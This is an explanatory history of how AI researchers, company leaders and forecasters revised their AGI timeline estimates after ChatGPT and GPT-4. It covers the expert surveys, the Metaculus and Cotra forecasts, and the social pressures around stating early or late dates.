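Developers had been able to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service since 2020, but when given a question, it might list similar questions instead of answering. OpenAI adapted a newer model, which had finished its main training in early 2022, for conversation (OpenAI, 2022).

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Next, people ranked several possible replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, the chatbot generated new replies, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

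OpenAI had already used human feedback to train InstructGPT, an earlier model available to developers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* describes another model trained this way that came out at almost the same time as ChatGPT. The sample conversations used to train ChatGPT were new, and they made some difference. When OpenAI asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the place.

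ChatGPT still made things up. OpenAI said one reason was that the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against. The reward model was trained to predict which replies people would like, and people often like confident answers that are wrong.

The biggest change for most users was that ChatGPT was free and worked like a messaging app. OpenAI's staff did not expect much from it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected their accounts from early 2023, including Greg Brockman's admission that "None of us were that enamored by it." The company had shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022, then revived it in November after more specialized versions failed to catch on with its employees. John Schulman, one of its developers, expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular. These accounts are believable because they make OpenAI look less far-sighted. They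 also suggest that people who worked with language models every day did not see ChatGPT as a great technical advance.

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. According to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest growing user base* (2023), TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its estimate on another firm's measurements of web traffic, so the exact number is uncertain.

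### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The company tested it on exams written for people, without training it specifically for those exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. The table gives some of the results from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), as percentiles among human test-takers.

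| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | About 90th | About 10th |
| LSAT, for law school applicants | About 88th | About 40th |
| GRE verbal, for graduate school applicants | About 99th | About 63rd |
| GRE writing | About 54th | About 54th |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 99th to 100th | 31st to 33rd |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 8th to 22nd | 8th to 22nd |
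| AMC 10, a high school math contest | 6th to 12th | 10th to 19th |
| Codeforces, a programming contest site | Below 5th | Below 5th |

GPT-4 did best on exams that rewarded broad knowledge. It was no better than its predecessor at writing about literature, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made reasoning errors, invented facts and did not learn from experience.

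The bar exam result got the most attention and the closest scrutiny from critics. Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* found that the 90th percentile came from figures for a February sitting in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, so they score lower than most candidates. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among people who passed.

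The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the bar exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*. Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 scored about as well on the exam as a typical newly qualified lawyer, and its predecessor had scored near the bottom. But the weak essay scores matter, since much of a lawyer's work is writing. The bar exam also doesn't test finding out the facts of a case or dealing with a client for months, both of which a lawyer has to do.

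OpenAI's report contained another result that got less publicity but bore more directly on timelines. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss, or prediction error, from much smaller models. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute used in training and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the small models. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was still accurate.

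OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct code for a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. A laboratory could therefore sometimes predict a larger model's abilities in addition to its loss, but not reliably. For example, on a test of judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

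### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Eight days after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a 155-page study of the model. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. One of the researchers, Eric Horvitz, had tried five years earlier to interest OpenAI in projects other than beating people at games.

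Microsoft's researchers had tested GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They distrusted standard tests because the answers might have been in the model's training data, so they made up unusual tasks and judged the results themselves. They asked it to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers in a poem where every line rhymed. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book, so that they could support the laptop.

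In the best-known test, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in scientific papers. The version they tested worked only with text, but it produced code for a crude, recognizable unicorn. To check that it had not just copied the code, they deleted the horn, slightly scrambled the coordinates and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. GPT-4 put it in the right place on the head.

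"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported failures. GPT-4 gave 13 as the number of primes between 150 and 250, but found all 18 when asked to list them first. The researchers thought this was because the model writes one token after another and can't easily plan ahead or go back. They also noted that it had no long-term memory and couldn't keep learning.

These gaps call the paper's title into question. Bubeck and colleagues used a group of psychologists' 1994 definition of intelligence, which included reasoning, planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 was weak at planning and didn't learn from experience, so it fell short of their own definition and was much further from AGI in the usual sense.

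Other scientists objected to the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations. He noted that the researchers had called their own approach subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same early version of GPT-4. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that nobody could judge how original the model's answers were while OpenAI kept its training data secret. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also benefited from the claim.

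The tests are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could handle some problems it was unlikely to have seen, but little evidence of how often. The paper's title suggests that such terms had become more acceptable. In about 2002 Ben Goertzel had worried that "Real AI" was too controversial for a book title. In 2023 senior scientists at one of the world's largest companies put "artificial general intelligence" in the title of a paper about a product their employer was selling.

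### Hinton, Bengio and Aaronson change their estimates

Three well-known computer scientists described in 2023 how wrong they thought they had been. The table gives the estimates in their own terms.

| Who and when | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, March 2023 | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | Recent progress |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | 30 to 50 years or longer | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | GPT-4, and the advantages of digital over biological learning |
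| Yoshua Bengio, summer 2023 | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | ChatGPT's command of language and GPT-4's reasoning |
| Scott Aaronson, December 2023 | Possibly thousands of years | No date | The success of larger neural networks |

Hinton's earlier estimates in the table are his own recollections, which changed by up to ten years in about five weeks. Martin Ford's interview with him in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) is a better record. When Ford asked whether AGI was feasible, Hinton replied "Oh, yes", but thought machines would take "quite a long time" to reason as well as people. Ford then asked about a machine holding a two-hour conversation as well as a human being, and Hinton saw a reasonable chance of this in 10 to 100 years. He told Ford that people should worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses, not ultra-intelligent systems.

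That December, VentureBeat wrote in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis* that AGI was "nowhere close to being a reality". The phrase was not Hinton's, though he did say that AI was "not going to replace you". He objected to the term AGI because it suggested a single robot that would suddenly be smarter than people. By November 2020, according to Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he thought deep learning would eventually "be able to do everything", but only after quite a few conceptual breakthroughs.

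Counted from the interview dates, Hinton's 2018 range was 2028 to 2118, and his May 2023 range was 2028 to 2043. The comparison is rough because the two questions were different. The earliest date hardly moved, and the main change was that Hinton no longer believed AI might take most of a century.

*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* reproduces his explanations from that spring. He had assumed that neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain and would improve as they became more like it. He now thought they might already learn better than the brain. He estimated that a large language model had about a trillion connections, compared with a hundred trillion in a brain, but held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person.

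He also argued that digital systems could share what they learned. Ten thousand copies of the same network could each train on different data and then average the changes to their connections, so every copy would benefit from all the data. No two brains are wired alike, so people can't do this and have to teach each other slowly, with words.

This second argument didn't depend on any new result. In 2018 Hinton had already told Ford that people couldn't pass on their connection strengths, and that advanced AI would need communities of systems to share the work of learning. GPT-4 seems to have made him take the consequences more seriously. He gave it a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, where yellow paint fades to white within a year, and asked how to have all the rooms white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow, and he hadn't thought it could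 reason that way.

It isn't clear exactly when Hinton changed his mind. The New York Times, which reported his resignation from Google on May 1, 2023, dated the change to 2022. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he dated it to the spring of 2023. He said he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and because he was 75 and found technical work harder. But he had given CBS his estimate of 20 years or less in March, before he left, so his job had not stopped him from stating a shorter timeline.

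In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for mistakes and found enough to reassure himself that it was far from human reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed. He concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He had not expected this.

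GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, which Bengio had argued in his papers would need new ingredients. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this just by using more compute and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. For both reasons, he could no longer defend an estimate of decades to centuries for human-level AI.

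Bengio worked at a university, so he had less to gain from predicting a shorter timeline than a company founder did. He also found the conclusion painful because it made him doubt the value of his career. He had read Stuart Russell's arguments about the dangers of superhuman AI in 2019, but they had little effect on him while the technology seemed distant. His reversal and Hinton's weren't fully independent. Both men were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Bengio credited a May 2023 talk by Hinton with explaining why human-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

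Neither Hinton nor Bengio has since gone back to long timelines. Hinton later told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In January 2026, Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* reported that Bengio considered it possible that AI could do most human tasks within five years, but also that progress might be slower if the technology hit unexpected limits.

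Aaronson had changed his mind during the pandemic, but wrote about it in December 2023, after people on Twitter mocked a 2009 podcast he had recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He partly defended his younger self, arguing that Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to advance through larger neural networks either, and had seemed to think someone would discover a revolutionary key to intelligence. Ray Kurzweil had predicted rapid progress, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson didn't trust his method.

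Aaronson still thought he had reasoned badly. In 2009 he believed the humble position was to admit he had no idea when AGI would come. In practice he then behaved as if nothing would change, and asked for proof only from people who predicted change. He did not replace his old guess with a date, and wrote that he didn't know whether his colleagues were right that language models would soon run out of text to learn from and stop improving.

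Some experts who replied to the essay had been just as surprised. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 the theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He concluded that researchers had overestimated both their own understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence. The old skepticism looks more reasonable given that it rested on the best theory available, but that theory's failure also means it gave little reason to think AGI was still far away.

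Demis Hassabis had always wanted to build AGI, so he had less to reverse. In December 2018 he told VentureBeat that there was "still much further to go", because AI systems couldn't transfer what they learned from one subject to another. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports that in May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. By then he was running Google's main effort to catch up with OpenAI, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic.

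### The extinction statement

In March 2023 Musk and Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton didn't, because he thought that if Americans stopped, people in China would carry on.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a much shorter statement. In one sentence, the center called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Bill Gates also signed, as did Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who in 2018 had doubted that a breakthrough was imminent.

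In 2016, a senior researcher anonymously mocked Nick Bostrom in Oren Etzioni's poll. By mid-2023, a scientist or executive could sign a warning about extinction alongside many respected peers. Signing was also easy because the statement included no date, no mention of AGI and no call to stop building anything, which helps explain why the heads of three leading laboratories could support it. Someone could sign because they thought AI had a small chance of killing everyone in fifty years. The signatures are strong evidence that people had become freer to discuss the danger, but we can infer little from them about when the signers expected human-level AI.

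### Companies adopt the word

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and Shane Legg's title changed from chief scientist to chief AGI scientist. TIME reported later that year that about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's employees, belonged to an AGI discussion group that Legg had started. Legg still stood by his 2011 forecast of even odds of AGI by 2028.

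Two other Google researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, went further in an October 2023 essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the best language models were general because they could handle so many subjects and tasks, despite their mistakes. This standard was much lower than the usual one, so the essay shows how the term "AGI" could spread partly because people were applying it to less capable systems.

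Amazon also adopted the term in 2023. It put Rohit Prasad, who had been head scientist for its voice assistant Alexa, in charge of a new team to build large language models and gave him the title of head scientist for artificial general intelligence. The team included researchers who had worked on Alexa. Amazon would have needed such models for its assistant and its cloud customers even if its managers had thought AGI was fifty years away, so the title is better evidence that the term had become fashionable than that Amazon expected AGI soon.

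At a New York Times conference in November 2023, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI could reach AGI within five years, if AGI meant a computer that could do about as well as an ordinary person on tests of intelligence. He repeated the estimate at Stanford in March 2024, but added that AGI might be much further off under other definitions, because scientists still disagreed about how human minds work. Nvidia sold most of the chips that companies would buy to build such systems. In a New Yorker profile, also in November 2023, Huang dismissed fears about AI, saying "All it's doing is processing data".

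Mark Zuckerberg's change was the most striking, given Meta's history. In January 2020 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, as Meta was then called, had said he didn't believe in AGI. On January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and make it widely available. He said the company would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips by the end of the year.

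Zuckerberg gave practical reasons for pursuing general intelligence in an interview with The Verge. Meta had found that a good assistant needed a wide range of abilities, including reasoning and writing code, so working toward general intelligence would improve its products. He also said the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems, and Meta was competing to hire them. He had no short definition of general intelligence and gave no date for it. That April he said nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. He had adopted AGI as a goal, but his statements don't show that he expected it soon.

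### Those who did not move

Many experts saw the same products and kept their old views. The most prominent was Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, wrote on Twitter two days after Hinton's resignation became public that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilization was "baloney". Domingos was talking about danger, and surveys from that year are a better guide to what most researchers thought. The physicist Mark Srednicki, replying to Aaronson, said he had seen nothing to suggest that human-level AI was "anywhere close" and pointed out that ChatGPT couldn't reliably multiply. He said he would change his mind if an AI could find a particular, very difficult proof about prime numbers from basic facts.

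Satya Nadella's view is harder to classify. In June 2023 he told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." He was explaining why he looked forward to the technology, though out of context the quote can sound like doubt that AGI was near. He hoped AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and bring abundance to all eight billion people, and if AGI could do that, its early arrival would be good news. He gave no estimate of when it would come.

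Nadella's position had changed less than those of the people around him. Scott had signed the extinction statement two weeks earlier, and Horvitz had helped write the "Sparks" paper. In public, Nadella treated AGI as welcome if it came, and the software he sold didn't depend on it.

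## How widely opinion moved: surveys and forecasts from 2012 to 2026

Surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers thought than the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made news in 2023 because they changed their minds. The surveys suggest that researchers as a group hardly changed their forecasts for human-level AI between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then brought them forward by more than a decade in about fourteen months. Even then, researchers gave much later dates than most leaders of AI companies did. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question.

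### The main surveys

In 2006 many prominent researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years of AI, and the organizers polled the audience. Of the 123 people who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013.

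Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for their survey of 2012 and 2013, because people associated "artificial general intelligence" with a particular group. They defined the new term as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave even odds that such a machine would exist by 2040.

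That date is probably too early to represent the field. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the largest group of respondents, 72 of the 170, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who work on AGI may well expect it sooner. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Their median was 2050, still much sooner than the "hundreds or thousands of years" that Andrew Ng mentioned in 2015.

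The research group AI Impacts has since run larger surveys by writing to all, or a random half, of the people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The table shows Müller and Bostrom's survey first, then the three AI Impacts surveys with published results.

| Date | Who received it | Replies | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
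| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| | | | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | Every task | 2060 |
| | | | Every occupation | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | Every task | 2047 |
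| | | | Every occupation | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains that its definition was more demanding than the earlier one, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't mean that researchers became more pessimistic after 2013. Building a machine that does everything better and more cheaply than people, as the 2017 definition required, is much harder than building one that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

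The three later surveys used nearly identical questions, so they are easier to compare. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year. In a separate survey from late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also found a date of 2060. They questioned some of the 2016 respondents again, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

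Kevin Scott changed his mind about language models in 2019, and GPT-3 impressed Gwern Branwen and Scott Aaronson in 2020. The typical AI researcher had not made a similar shift by the summer of 2022. Between August 2022 and October 2023, the date researchers forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, most likely because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave answers similar to the rest.

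Researchers did not rule out AGI within a decade even in 2016, when they gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2025. Forecasts also differed widely by where respondents had gone to college. Those who had gone to college in Asia gave even odds of AGI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had gone in North America. By 2023 the gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else was 11 years.

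AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon".

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's forecasts, showing how the probability rose from year to year. They then averaged the curves:

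F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability person i assigns to machines succeeding by year t, and n is the number of people. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap came from the questions and not from a difference between the two groups.

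The questions differed in several ways. For example, only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who expected a war or an economic collapse might give a later date for occupations.

That could explain the gap only if researchers were extraordinarily gloomy. The median answer gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, assuming no disruption, but only a 10% chance of doing every occupation within 50 years. If every task includes every occupation, then

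chance of every occupation ≥ chance of no disruption × 50%

For the left side to be only 10%, the chance of no major disruption could be at most 20%, so the typical researcher would have to think a major disruption was at least 80% likely. The calculation is rough because it combines answers from two groups, but disruption is still unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about difficult jobs one by one could make full automation seem further away. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own.

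Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean a short, well-defined exercise, like those in AI tests, and "occupation" to include physical work, responsibility and dealing with people. Some may have thought about when employers would replace workers, although they were instructed to consider only what was technically possible.

The 2016 results give this explanation some support. Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in North America expected machines to do every task in 74 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take about 124 years. The later date was for one familiar job, so respondents didn't have to imagine a last occupation that was unusually hard to automate.

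AI Impacts found another wording effect in 2023. It asked half the respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success, and the other half how likely success was within a fixed number of years. When the question was about machines doing every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers.

### What the surveys say about expert opinion

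Experts expect human-level AI by 2047 according to their answers to one survey question, but not until the next century according to their answers to another. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people report the earlier date far more often. When he combined both questions and used medians instead of averages, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

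Researchers disagreed even more than this suggests. By Adamczewski's figures, a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Changes in the forecasts over time are more informative than the dates themselves, because wording that pushes answers in one direction should do so in every survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers therefore probably did come to expect AGI sooner, though how soon is unclear.

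They changed their minds less about specific abilities. Forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents already expected most of these within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But in the version of the paper published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compare the later surveys with the 2016 survey. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 milestones they could compare had moved later.

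People who care about AGI might be more likely to answer a survey about it. To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when AGI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. Most of the dates are therefore quick guesses by people who know a lot about AI but have spent little time forecasting it.

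### Researchers and company leaders

Company leaders usually gave much earlier dates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2026–27 for Dario Amodei, 2029 for Elon Musk and 2030–35 for Demis Hassabis. The gap between these dates and other researchers' forecasts is large, but it can't be measured precisely because the dates come from interviews and social media posts, without probabilities or a shared definition. Not everyone at the companies agreed. The same list gives 2040 to 2050 or later for Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

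Many academics also doubted the companies' methods. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose fellows Oren Etzioni had polled in 2016, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't show when they expected AGI, because someone could think a new idea was necessary and still expect researchers to find it within five years.

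*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) gives two explanations for the difference. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies. If he is right, employees could sincerely expect AGI soon without their employers having persuaded them.

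Comparing company researchers' forecasts with academics' could help test these explanations, but AI Impacts hasn't published separate dates for the two groups. About 82% of its 2016 respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some overlap. In 2023, people in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents' backgrounds, including where they worked, affected their forecasts, and found that most characteristics made little difference.

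This suggests that working for a company doesn't by itself lead a researcher to expect AGI much sooner. But "industry" includes many companies that aren't trying to build AGI. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could have expected it much sooner without changing the industry average much.

Some evidence comes from inside DeepMind, where about a quarter of the staff had joined Shane Legg's AGI group by 2023. The group had an internal messaging channel and held meetings to discuss new ideas or hear outside speakers. Legg described its members to TIME as "just a bunch of people at DeepMind who are passionate about AGI".

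By then, an employee could discuss AGI at work without embarrassment. But joining a messaging channel takes little effort, and members could have been curious, worried or skeptical. About three-quarters of the staff hadn't joined, even though the company's founders had set out to build AGI.

In 2019, some people cited a survey as showing that most technology executives expected the singularity within ten years. The origin of this claim is unclear, and the claim should carry no weight unless someone can produce the questions and say who answered them. Executives may also have understood "singularity" in very different ways. Any who took it to mean runaway self-improvement were predicting something well beyond AGI.

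### Metaculus and Cotra's model

On Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers on the accuracy of their forecasts, users predict when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The median forecast moved from around 2070 in 2020 to the early 2030s by early 2025.

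This change was much larger than the one in the researcher surveys. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since a system could pass those tests and still be unable to do many jobs. The forecasters also choose to take part, and different people may have joined as interest in AI grew. Some of them have scored well on short-term questions, but nobody can score their AGI forecasts until the question resolves.

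In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimate on calculations rather than a survey.

She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute the training would take. One used the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and another used the far larger amount performed by all animal brains during evolution. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce this requirement, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how much a company would be willing to spend. From these estimates she calculated, for each year, the probability that somebody could afford enough compute. Her median was about 2050.

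In August 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to about 2040. She said this was mostly because she had thought more about the question and discussed it with others, not because of particular events. Like several insiders, she changed her forecast before ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey that same month and found that researchers' forecasts had moved by only one year since 2016.

Her model made it easier to see where a forecast might be wrong. Critics later focused on her assumption about algorithmic progress, which had been faster than she allowed for. She had relied on the only study of it available at the time. But the model could not show whether enough compute would lead to transformative AI, the main point that people like LeCun disputed.

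### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of computer scientists, economists, other experts, and forecasters with good records, which it surveys every month. The institute intended its first main report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to track what these groups expect from AI and why. The institute can see whether the same people change their minds, while AI Impacts mostly surveys different people each time.

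The institute soon had its own problem with wording. It offered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI could write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days and outperform any human software engineer. According to the post *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The experts had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, which is different from the scenario's probability. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to judge that progress generously. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report's wording in November 2025.

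The panel's experts were also divided over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem of this kind without human help.

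In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with what happened. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

People with very different timelines can therefore agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what will follow from them. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, whose AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again in November 2026, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil doubts that better scores will quickly lead to AI that can take over most research and other work.

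The institute asked its panel about timelines again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes the questions, which covered what could block AGI by 2040 and when the rapid scenario might arrive. The answers about obstacles could show whether experts disagreed about the technology itself or about things like regulation and chip supply.

Researchers have also become more worried about the pace of progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is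 uncertain. A researcher might want to slow development because of dangers that don't depend on AGI, such as cyberattacks, or because even a small chance of AGI arriving soon seems too risky.

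## The social cost of expecting AGI late, from 2019 to 2026

Before ChatGPT, people in AI risked ridicule mainly for expecting AGI soon. Some now say that people are instead penalized for saying they expect it late. The social cost of stating that belief might include losing status among peers, job offers, grants, investment or access to decision-makers. People who expect AGI late might also censor themselves to avoid these losses.

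Nobody appears to have studied this social cost systematically, for example by asking employees anonymously whether they hide their timelines at work. The evidence consists of essays, interviews and forum posts, mostly by well-known people who could easily find other work, so it would not include a junior engineer who kept quiet to protect a job.

The table grades the evidence for each cost. No cost is graded "documented," which would require a record from the time that ties a loss to the belief. "Attested" means someone involved has described the loss, and "inferred" means people have only reasoned from incentives or circumstances.

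| Cost | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Attested | Forecasters describe unwanted labels and rival camps |
| Access | Attested for one person, with other likely causes | Yann LeCun lost influence at Meta while disagreeing with its strategy |
| Self-censorship | Inferred | LeCun thought colleagues wanted him to keep quiet, but he kept talking |
| Hiring | Inferred | Some laboratories prefer recruits who share their goals |
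| Funding | Inferred and disputed | Critics have accused funders of favoring early dates and of favoring late ones |

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made an early version of the complaint in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that several pressures pushed people toward short timelines whether or not the dates were right. One was funding, because donors and investors have more reason to fund work now if they think AGI is close. Another was hostility toward people who criticized deep learning. She also objected that some people who expected AGI soon kept their reasons secret, saying the details might help someone build it faster, so outsiders had no way to check those reasons.

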